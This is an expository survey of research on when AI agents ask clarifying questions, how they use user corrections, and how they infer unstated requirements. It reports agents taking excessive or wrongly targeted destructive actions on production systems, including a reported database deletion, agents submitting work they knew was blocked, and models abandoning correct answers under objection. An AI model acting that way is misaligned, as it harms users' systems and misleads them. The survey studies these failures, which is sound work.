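Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on seven of the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's questions tended to be specific. For example, it asked whether to use data for the first quarter of the fiscal year or of the calendar year, which is the question the assistant in the quarterly-report example should have asked.

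The study describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but a rate of 52% doesn't show that. Every task lacked something, and the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so a model that asked in every session would have been following its instructions. Whether 52% is too high depends on how many sessions had a gap worth asking about. If 70 of the 100 did, GPT-5.2 failed to ask in at least 18 of them. If only 20 did, because agents could work around the other gaps, it asked needlessly in at least 32. To detect over-asking, the study would have needed some sessions in which nothing was missing.

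When the models asked, their first question came 43% of the way through on average for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. Gulati and colleagues consider this far too late for questions about goals. That would be right for tasks like those in MCP-Atlas. But these sessions used office tasks, where supplying a missing goal didn't raise the success rate no matter when it was supplied, so they can't show that asking late did any harm.

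Claude asked questions less often than GPT-5.2 but completed more of its sessions successfully, 11% compared with 3%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number. But the simulated user replied to any question with the missing information, so a better question wouldn't have brought a better answer. Claude may simply have been better at these tasks.

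### Gaps that appear only during the work

Even if early answers are worth the most, an agent can ask everything before it starts only if it can tell in advance what it will need to know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half questions that the agent must answer by querying a database. Each task contains three to five blockers, pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that prevent a correct result, and most of these come to light as the agent works. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", but neither the database nor its documentation defines how short a quick stop is.

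The agent can ask a simulated person questions at any time. The simulated person answers questions about the blockers and replies only "irrelevant question" to anything else. Trinh and colleagues checked that agents could hardly ever pass without asking and that at least one model could usually pass when given all the answers.

In one test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 could read the request and ask questions but couldn't look at the database. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. The rate fell most for missing and ambiguous details, because the model had to see the data to notice them. Contradictions were easier to spot in advance because they often appear in the request itself.

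The best time to ask is often after the agent has looked around but before it has changed anything. It can read a database without committing to an interpretation, but it has to choose one to build a report. The results on the freelance jobs in *SWE-Clar* fit this advice. GPT-5.6 Luna passed far more of them when it asked all its questions before coding than when it could also ask while coding. However, asking everything before coding can't help with a gap that appears only when the agent runs its first version of the program.

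Agents did badly on *HiL-Bench* even though they could ask questions at any point. In the table, a task again counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks passed with complete information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Software tasks passed with complete information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
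| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

As in *SWE-Clar*, a single unresolved gap fails a task, so the pass rates make the agents' judgement look worse than it is. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four only about 14% of the time, if the chances were independent. The share of blockers resolved is a better measure of judgement, but it is also low, especially for software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so many common programming patterns that they readily fill a gap with a standard solution, even when the project needs a different one.

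The GPT models failed mostly because they didn't detect the gaps, while Claude more often detected them but continued. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude identified in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work. The older models similarly could identify ambiguous questions but answered them without comment.

Trinh and colleagues also penalise irrelevant questions. Their main score, Ask-F1, combines precision P (the share of questions that were about a blocker) with recall R (the share of blockers resolved):

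Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that resolved four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, would have a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. On software tasks, about three in four of Claude's questions were irrelevant by this measure, though some may have been sensible questions about details the benchmark hadn't listed. The score also treats all blockers as equally important, so it doesn't measure whether an agent prioritizes the most serious ones.

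Reinforcement learning can teach agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues used it to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about an unresolved blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward for the share of blockers it found. After training, it asked more relevant questions, found more blockers, and passed more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which they take as evidence that the model learned to recognise gaps in general.

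The reward is lenient toward irrelevant questions, though. Even without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. And since every task in training and testing contained blockers, the results don't show whether the model would avoid asking questions when it had everything it needed. One of Reflection's models still asked in that situation after similar training.

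### When a wrong guess does damage

A wrong guess in *HiL-Bench* fails a test, but an agent with access to live computer systems can do irreversible harm. In 2026, an agent that was reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that car-rental businesses relied on for software.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, turned incidents like this into 69 families of routine tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. For each family, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels) and how clearly they identify the target (four levels, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates). They also differ in potential damage (two levels), placing the task either in a contained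 setting or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread.

The agents could run commands without approval. Afterwards, a program compared the system's state with the correct one. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had changed anything other than the intended object, and an excessive action if the agent had done something broader or more destructive than the task required. Many runs had both faults.

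| Agent software and model | Correct and nothing more | Wrong target | Excessive action | Either fault | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
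| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The agents therefore overstepped in 27–46% of all runs. The figure in Ji and colleagues' abstract, 56–68%, is higher because it covers only the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 would rank first on a benchmark that counted only finished tasks. It did the right thing most often and also overstepped most often, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked.

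Unclear targets lowered the share of correct runs the most. Among runs in which agents acted, the share that were correct and went no further than they should fell from 68% when the instruction named a unique target to 9% when it was vaguest about the target. Agents changed the wrong thing in 75% of those vaguest runs, typically by picking a plausible object from what they could see. Unclear wording about the action lowered the share of correct runs less, from 51% to 29%.

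Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, which makes sense because an agent that can see five old branches has a specific question to ask. Vague wording about the action had a less consistent effect. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30% of runs when the action was clearest, 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness, and 50% when it was least clear. Ji and colleagues think a very vague instruction gives the agent nothing specific to ask about.

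The potential damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs in contained settings and 64.0% on shared or production systems, and their actions there were no more careful. Claude Code with Haiku asked slightly more often when more damage was possible (47% against 42%). Under value-of-information theory, the difference should have been large, because a question is more valuable when a mistake would do more damage.

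This doesn't prove that agents ignore danger, because only the wording of the instruction changed between the two levels. An agent that judged the danger from the files and systems would have seen no difference. The models were also small or inexpensive, and more capable models may pay more attention to such warnings. Still, the agents were often reckless where a single change affects many things at once. They took excessive actions in 60% of runs on tasks that controlled software releases or traffic to the software, and in 77% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with between 14% and 38% on the other seven kinds of task.

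### What developers prescribe and ship

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In a March 2026 post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects an agent with an underspecified request to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

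OpenAI has updated the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new Spec has a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also revises the guidance on controlling side effects and telling users about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with an earlier version and found them similar in practice.

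This advice is sensible and agrees with the theory, which favors guessing when a mistake would do little harm and taking care otherwise. But it leaves the model to judge which case it is in, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that models have been poor at this. In the Codex software, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini acted in 47% of runs in contained settings and 49% on shared or production systems. That test predates the new Spec, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the models it has in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

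Developers also give agents ways to ask users questions. Anthropic's Claude Code has an AskUserQuestion tool, and OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor have interactive modes. Trinh and colleagues say agents rarely use these at the right time.

The software around the model seems to affect how often it asks. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in Codex but only 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, and advise people to choose software with a proper tool for asking. However, Codex-5.1-mini overstepped just as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and completed fewer tasks correctly in Codex (15.5% against 25.3%). At least for this model, the extra questions don't seem to have come when it was about to make a mistake.

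Coding agents can also ask permission before taking an action. Unlike a clarifying question, a permission prompt comes after the agent has decided what to do, and the user can only approve or refuse. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts. Anthropic cites the resulting fatigue as a reason for offering an auto mode.

Prompts can be useful even when users approve most of them. If each of the 7% that users refuse would have been a mistake, a prompt is worth showing whenever the mistake would do more than about 14 times as much harm as the interruption. That justifies asking before deleting a production database, but not before reformatting a file. Prompts before harmless actions can also make the important ones less effective, because users who have learned to approve everything may approve the deletion too. Ji and colleagues recommend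 having the operating system require confirmation for broad or irreversible actions, so that this doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

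## Why do models still fail after the user has explained?

A clarifying question helps only if the model uses the answer correctly. Suppose the employee explains that they meant fiscal quarters, and the assistant changes the report's title but leaves July's figures in the table. The report is still wrong, even though the assistant had all the information it needed. Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon something correct because the user objected to it.

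### Revealing a request piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) measured how much worse models do when they receive the same information gradually rather than all at once. The study used about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks. The tasks were writing Python code, database queries, commands for other software, table captions and document summaries, and solving school maths problems.

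They then split each instruction into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later piece adds a fact. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation, so a model could get a missing fact by asking about it.

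The 15 models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the original instruction. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93% of the time with complete instructions and 46% of the time when it received them gradually. Rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of the drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. The scoring even favoured the gradual conversations, since a model could try an answer after every message and only its best attempt counted.

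Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. The paper concludes that models mainly become less reliable.

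That conclusion follows partly from the definitions. Four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. A model that solves such a problem in six runs out of ten scores 100 for aptitude and 100 for unreliability, so a drop in its chance of success from 100% to 60% would count entirely as lost consistency. The measure does show that a model that has failed can often succeed if it starts again, but it doesn't identify a separate cause.

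### An early guess that stays in the conversation

A model that answers the snowball problem before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. The wrong three-hour answer becomes part of the prompt for every later reply, and the model may adjust it instead of solving the problem again.

Laban and colleagues found several signs that early guesses contribute to these failures. In the code and maths tasks, models scored 31 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. Their answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, possibly because the models had patched old code. But the problems that models answer early may differ from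 those where they wait, so these comparisons don't prove that early guesses cause the failures.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the model's own earlier replies cause the failure. They took finished conversations based on the same kind of split instructions, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, whereas revealing the instructions gradually had lowered the five models' scores by about 19 points, so the earlier replies explain only part of the loss.

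Although the average effect was small, blanking the model's earlier replies raised scores by 22 points for commands to other software and lowered them by 13 points for code. Scores for code plausibly fell because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. In the tasks with right or wrong answers, blanking the replies corrected 51% of the failures but caused 15% of the successes to fail.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since a model can give a different answer when it tries again. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations with a small Qwen model. The model scored 36 points higher when its earlier replies were blanked than when it wrote a new final answer with those replies intact. An early guess can therefore do real harm, but deleting all the model's earlier replies is a poor general remedy.

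Models can also underuse information from some earlier messages. When Laban and colleagues' simulated user supplied documents over eight messages, 20% of the citations in the final summary were to documents from the last message, compared with 8% each for the second and third. A model may also retain a fact without applying it fully. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Grok 4.5 retained the fact that a user had a cat and recognized that lilies are toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after the user had revised it several times. Its earlier replies still contained the old prices.

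Models can also stop meeting earlier requirements when users add new ones. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o, over eight rounds of changes to each program. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the programs lost something that had worked earlier.

### Does it help to repeat everything?

The obvious remedy is to restate the whole request. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on four of their tasks. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces of the request whenever they added a new one. In the other, the user waited until the end, then told the model that its answers so far were wrong and listed every piece.

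| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Giving GPT-4o the full list at the end closed about half of its gap. This result is also the best evidence that the conversation itself hurts performance. By the last message, the model had exactly the same list as in the second row and had already had several chances to answer, yet it scored 14 points lower.

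Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong. The user can ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, then paste the result into a new chat. The employee should check that summary first, because the assistant could have listed its own guess about calendar quarters as something the employee requested.

Two simpler remedies did little. Telling GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its score by about 1 point. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made single replies much more consistent but didn't do the same for conversations. With the temperature at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, the gap between good and bad runs was still about 30 points. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

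Training works better, at least for small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five open models in two stages.

1. They fine-tuned each model on conversations in which it holds back or asks for a missing detail until it has everything, and only then answers.
2. They compared two versions of the same model. The original read all the details in one message, while the version in training received them one at a time and wrote its own replies along the way. Training moved the second version's probabilities for each token of the final answer towards the original's.

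Before the two stages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 71.5% of maths problems when they were given as a single list and 44.7% when they were given over gradual messages. After both stages, it solved 71.7% from gradual messages. The five models recovered 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost, and all but the smallest did about as well as before on complete requests.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from behaviour, not a lack of ability. The results support that for school maths, since the models themselves produced the final answers used as training targets. After the first stage alone, which taught models to wait, the Llama model reached only 55.6%, partly because models trained this way tended to keep holding back when they should have answered.

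### Do newer models still have this problem?

Laban's team repeated their test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of these models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original study. That study used different settings and counted a model's best attempt rather than its last, so it is safer to compare models within one study than across the two.

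*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested how models handle users' changes of mind as well as details given late. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, then change the location to Brooklyn, or move on from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Every conversation ended with a request equivalent to the original benchmark problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.5 solved.

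| What happened in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request at the start | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| User added details twice | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| User revised details twice | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| User switched tasks twice | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

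When details came late, GPT-5.5 scored only 3 to 6 points lower in three of the four tasks, but 19 points lower in search. The conversations were shorter than many in the original study, which may explain part of the improvement. The software repair task had only 50 problems, so its 6-point drop represents three problems.

Switching tasks hurt performance more in maths and database queries. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted in the maths conversations, it was right 98% of the time after two added details and 82% after two switches. So the model sometimes lost track of the user's intent, but that explains only part of the problem. When the user switched tasks in the database conversations, restating the correct intent at every turn raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved with a single request.

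Some drops in performance during a conversation have other causes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests in *ToolTurns* (2026) and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the model that judged the answers couldn't see evidence from earlier turns, so it may have marked some good answers as unsupported. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search documents before answering, and found that for some of them, much of the loss came from rewording the question as a set of clues rather than from spreading the clues over several messages. Neither Tack and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, so their results don't show how much of the problem remains in the strongest current models.

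### Asking correctly and answering wrongly

In the experiments described so far, the user mostly volunteered the missing details. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, looked at what happens when the model has to ask for them. They fine-tuned two small models on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company finances that contains both clear and ambiguous questions. They scored the final answer separately from the choice between asking and answering.

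Before training, both models almost always answered ambiguous questions directly. After it, the Llama model asked for clarification in 68% of ambiguous cases and the Qwen model in 71%. But when they did ask, their final answers were correct only 28% and 18% of the time.

At these rates, out of 100 ambiguous questions, the Llama model would fail to ask for clarification on 32, ask but still answer incorrectly on 49, and answer 19 correctly. For Qwen, the figures would be 29, 58 and 13. About 60% of Llama's errors and two thirds of Qwen's therefore came after the model had correctly decided to ask.

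Su and Healey argue that the main obstacle for models is using the user's reply. Their test doesn't quite show this, because it counted any clarifying question as the right decision, even one about the wrong detail. The simulated user answered those questions only with "irrelevant", so the model never received the information it needed. A better test would give the model the right question and its answer, then compare the result with its performance on the same request written out in full.

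The difficulty may also be limited to weaker models. On the freelance jobs in *SWE-Clar*, much stronger models rarely misunderstood a requirement that the client had fully disclosed.

### When a correct correction doesn't work

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models correct a wrong answer after being told what is wrong with it, under nearly ideal conditions. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions in maths, science and general knowledge. Whenever an answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its explanation. The answering model could then try again, up to ten attempts in all.

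Better feedback helped a lot. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, Llama 4 Maverick ended with 73.3% of its answers correct when it was given explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But progress slowed after two to four rounds of feedback, and the models levelled off below the score Jiang and colleagues estimated they would reach if they used all the good feedback.

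Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts. In 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on the task, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude didn't use it properly. Poor feedback caused most of the rest. Even on multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two wrong options instead of trying the others.

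They looked for four explanations and found no support for any of them:

- Overconfidence: models that gave their first answer a higher probability were no less likely to correct it.
- Familiarity: models were no more resistant on subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, which they had probably met more often in training.
- Complexity: problems that needed more steps of reasoning didn't produce noticeably more resistance.
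- Unusually hard questions: different models got stuck on different ones.

These checks used rough measures, and some covered only Llama models, so they make the simple explanations less likely but don't rule them out. Jiang and colleagues call the behaviour "resistance", but some of it may be inability. A model can accept that it made a mistake in a long multiplication and then make another one. In one task, which applied the rules of base-16 arithmetic to ordinary numbers, no model got more than 20% right after all its attempts.

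The most successful remedy was to have the model produce 25 answers each time and discard any that it had already tried, which raised scores but didn't bring them up to the target. This method also relies on the feedback always being right, because it would discard a correct answer if a user mistakenly objected to it.

### When the model gives way

Jiang and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect that error, because models received feedback only on wrong answers. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini maths and medical questions, then disputed both right and wrong answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58% of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%.

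The study counts both kinds of change as sycophancy, but a good assistant should accept a valid correction. The 15% is the harmful part, and it understates the risk to a correct answer because the total also includes answers that were wrong to begin with. Models were most likely to abandon correct answers when the objection cited a source, so an assistant that judges objections by how authoritative they sound is easy to mislead.

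Making a model less stubborn can make it give way too easily, and vice versa. If developers rewarded a model for changing its answer whenever the user objects, it would do better in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where every objection was correct, but it would also abandon more correct answers in ordinary use. Training on users' approval can have the same effect. Rewarding the model for keeping its answer would reduce that error but make it ignore more valid corrections. A test has to include both valid and mistaken objections to show whether a model can tell them apart.

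### Corrections of intent and corrections of fact

How far a model should defer depends on what the user is correcting. If the employee says "No, I meant fiscal quarters", the assistant should accept it, because the employee knows what they meant. If the employee says that August's sales were $4.2 million, not $3.9 million, they may have misremembered, so the assistant should check the sales records.

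Probability theory gives the same advice. Let r be the probability that the assistant was right before the objection, a the chance that the user objects when it is right, and b the chance that they object when it is wrong. After an objection, the probability that the assistant was right is

r × a ÷ [r × a + (1 − r) × b].

Suppose the assistant was 90% sure of the sales figure, and the employee would dispute a correct figure 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. After the objection, the figure has a 60% chance of being right, so the assistant shouldn't simply give way, but it has good reason to recheck the figure.

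Now suppose the assistant was 90% sure that the employee meant calendar quarters. People rarely reject a reading that they intended, so a might be only 1%. With the other numbers unchanged, the employee's rejection lowers the chance that the assistant had understood correctly to 13%, so it should change the report at once.

This also explains why a single level of deference can't work for corrections of both fact and intent. A model that resists false corrections to its arithmetic may also resist a user's correction of how it read a request, and one that readily accepts a new reading may also accept false figures. The experiments that revealed requests in stages concern intent, while Jiang and colleagues and Fanous and colleagues studied questions with correct answers, so a model that does well in one set of studies may not do well in the other.

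Some corrections could be either instructions or factual mistakes. An employee who says "The third quarter starts in August" may be telling the assistant which calendar to use, or may be wrong about the company's accounts. The assistant can check the accounting calendar. If it shows a different start date, the assistant should ask whether the employee wants a report for the official quarter or for August to October.

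An assistant can also follow the user's intent without accepting every factual claim the user makes. The employee can decide which months the report covers and how it looks, but not what the company sold in August. If the records still show $3.9 million, the assistant should use that figure and point out the discrepancy.

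## What if the user does not know or will not say?

A clarifying question works only if the user has the answer and is willing to give it. Some users misunderstand their own task, and others haven't yet decided what they want. Users who know the answer may ignore the question or reply carelessly.

### Requirements the user has missed

Suppose an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries them. The shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation failed to arrive. If the agent builds the module as requested, customers will pay twice. Asking the owner what they meant wouldn't prevent this, because they did mean for the module to retry the payments.

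Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, use this case to explain three terms.

- Stated requirements are what the user asks for, which here is a retry.
- True requirements are what the work must do to succeed, which includes charging each order exactly once.
- Inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones. They start from the instruction and should change as the agent reads the code and records.

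Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs. If it treats the instruction as its objective instead, it never goes beyond the stated requirements.

To see how often this matters, they had annotators read 100 recorded coding sessions, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56% of sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. According to the abstract, 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions could have been inferred from the project. But the annotators counted anything the agent could have worked out from the session so far, including errors its own work had produced, so the agent may not have been able to infer all of that 52% at the start. The user still had to supply the other 48%, which the agent couldn't have inferred even later.

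### Testing whether agents can fill the gap

Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark, TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine-learning experiments. Each task has five true requirements, but the agent's instruction covers none of them in 39% of tasks, one in 50%, and two in 11%. The agent can read files, run experiments and question a simulated user, who knows only part of what the task needs and replies "I do not know" when asked about the rest. If the delivered work fails, the user reports one visible consequence, such as a customer paying twice, and the agent can try again, for a maximum of four deliveries.

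The agents worked under three conditions. In one, they had all five requirements in writing. In the other two, they had the incomplete instruction and a prompt. One prompt described the owner's messages as evidence that might be wrong about causes. The other, used in the literal condition, forbade the agents to infer anything beyond the instruction.

| Model | Requirements met, literal | Requirements met, as evidence | Requirements met, full instruction | Tasks completed, as evidence | Tasks completed, after four deliveries | Tasks completed, full instruction |
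|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.1% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 41.6% | 84.1% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6 Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
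| GLM-5.3 Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6 Flash | 30.6% | 55.3% | 94.4% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

With the incomplete instruction, the share of tasks the eight models completed at the first delivery was 53 to 67 percentage points lower. A task counts as complete only if the work meets all five requirements. The share of requirements met fell less, by 23 to 43 points. The study didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

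Telling agents to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wants raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 points over telling them to follow it literally. The literal prompt was extreme, since it told agents to leave even obvious defects alone. An agent with an ordinary prompt would probably fall between the two, so telling it to treat the instruction as evidence may help less in practice.

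Complaints from the user were of limited help. The models fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next delivery and 15% in the one after, but the other 40% remained. When the same models had the requirements behind those remaining problems in writing, they met 84% of them. A complaint describes a symptom, and the models tended to fix the symptom without finding the requirement behind it. In one task, the user reported that a program had left a connection open after a response ended. The requirement was to close the connection exactly once, whether the reading finished, failed or stopped halfway.

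Liu and colleagues also tried a planning mode, in which the agent investigates without editing anything, writes a plan and then carries it out. None of the three models they tested completed more tasks this way. Luna met slightly more requirements, but the share met by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek fell by 11 to 14 points, often because they stopped investigating too early and then followed an incomplete plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model itself has to improve, but they tried only one simple planning mode, and a better one might help.

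The agents often had the evidence but misused it. An audit examined 100 failed attempts, including some by four small models. In 25% of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21%, it ran a test whose output showed the fault but never fixed it. In 10%, it followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

### How far should an agent go beyond the request?

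An agent that infers what the user needs can also do things nobody asked for, and coding agents already do this often when instructions are vague. TiGanEval's design largely avoids this problem. Each requirement had to be something any reasonable owner of the project would need, and the researchers fixed the requirements before the agent began. Human reviewers then checked that the project contained enough evidence to work out each requirement, and that the evidence supported only one correct behaviour. The agent can therefore test its inference before delivery, for example by replaying a recorded payment and counting the charges.

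Most preferences leave no such evidence. An accounting calendar shows when the company's fiscal quarters begin, but not whether the employee wants fiscal quarters in this report. Last quarter's report is a better clue, though the employee may have disliked it. If the agent guesses wrong, it can't discover the mistake by experimenting on the files, and only the employee can correct it.

The benchmark also doesn't penalize extra work unless it breaks one of the five requirements, so it can't measure how often an agent does something unwanted when it treats instructions as evidence. The audit gives some reason to worry, since the agents that made up their own rules were also going beyond the instruction.

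An agent can correctly infer what a user wants and still lack permission to do it. If the logs show that the shop has already charged some customers twice, the owner should probably refund them. Preventing double charges is part of building a retry module that works, but refunding customers is a separate decision about the owner's money. The agent should report the problem and leave the refunds to the owner.

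### Wants that form during the work

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer yet, and it can't be found in the project either. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal, and the user asks for "a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind, but the user doesn't know. They find an emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. They realise only after seeing both that they want to reveal something personal in a restrained way.

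Kim and colleagues model this with a simulated user whose wants form a tree, from general to specific. If I_t is the set of wants the user has recognised by turn t, then

I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ {more specific wants that the reply asks about or shows}.

The user can talk only about what is already in I_t. Someone who wants a poem about a pet may not know that they want a cat, so asking "What type of pet?" does not help. A draft about a cat, or a question that suggested one, would let them recognise what they want. A draft about a dog can also help, because near misses gradually narrow the possibilities. Whether the reply is a question or a draft, it should give the user something concrete to react to.

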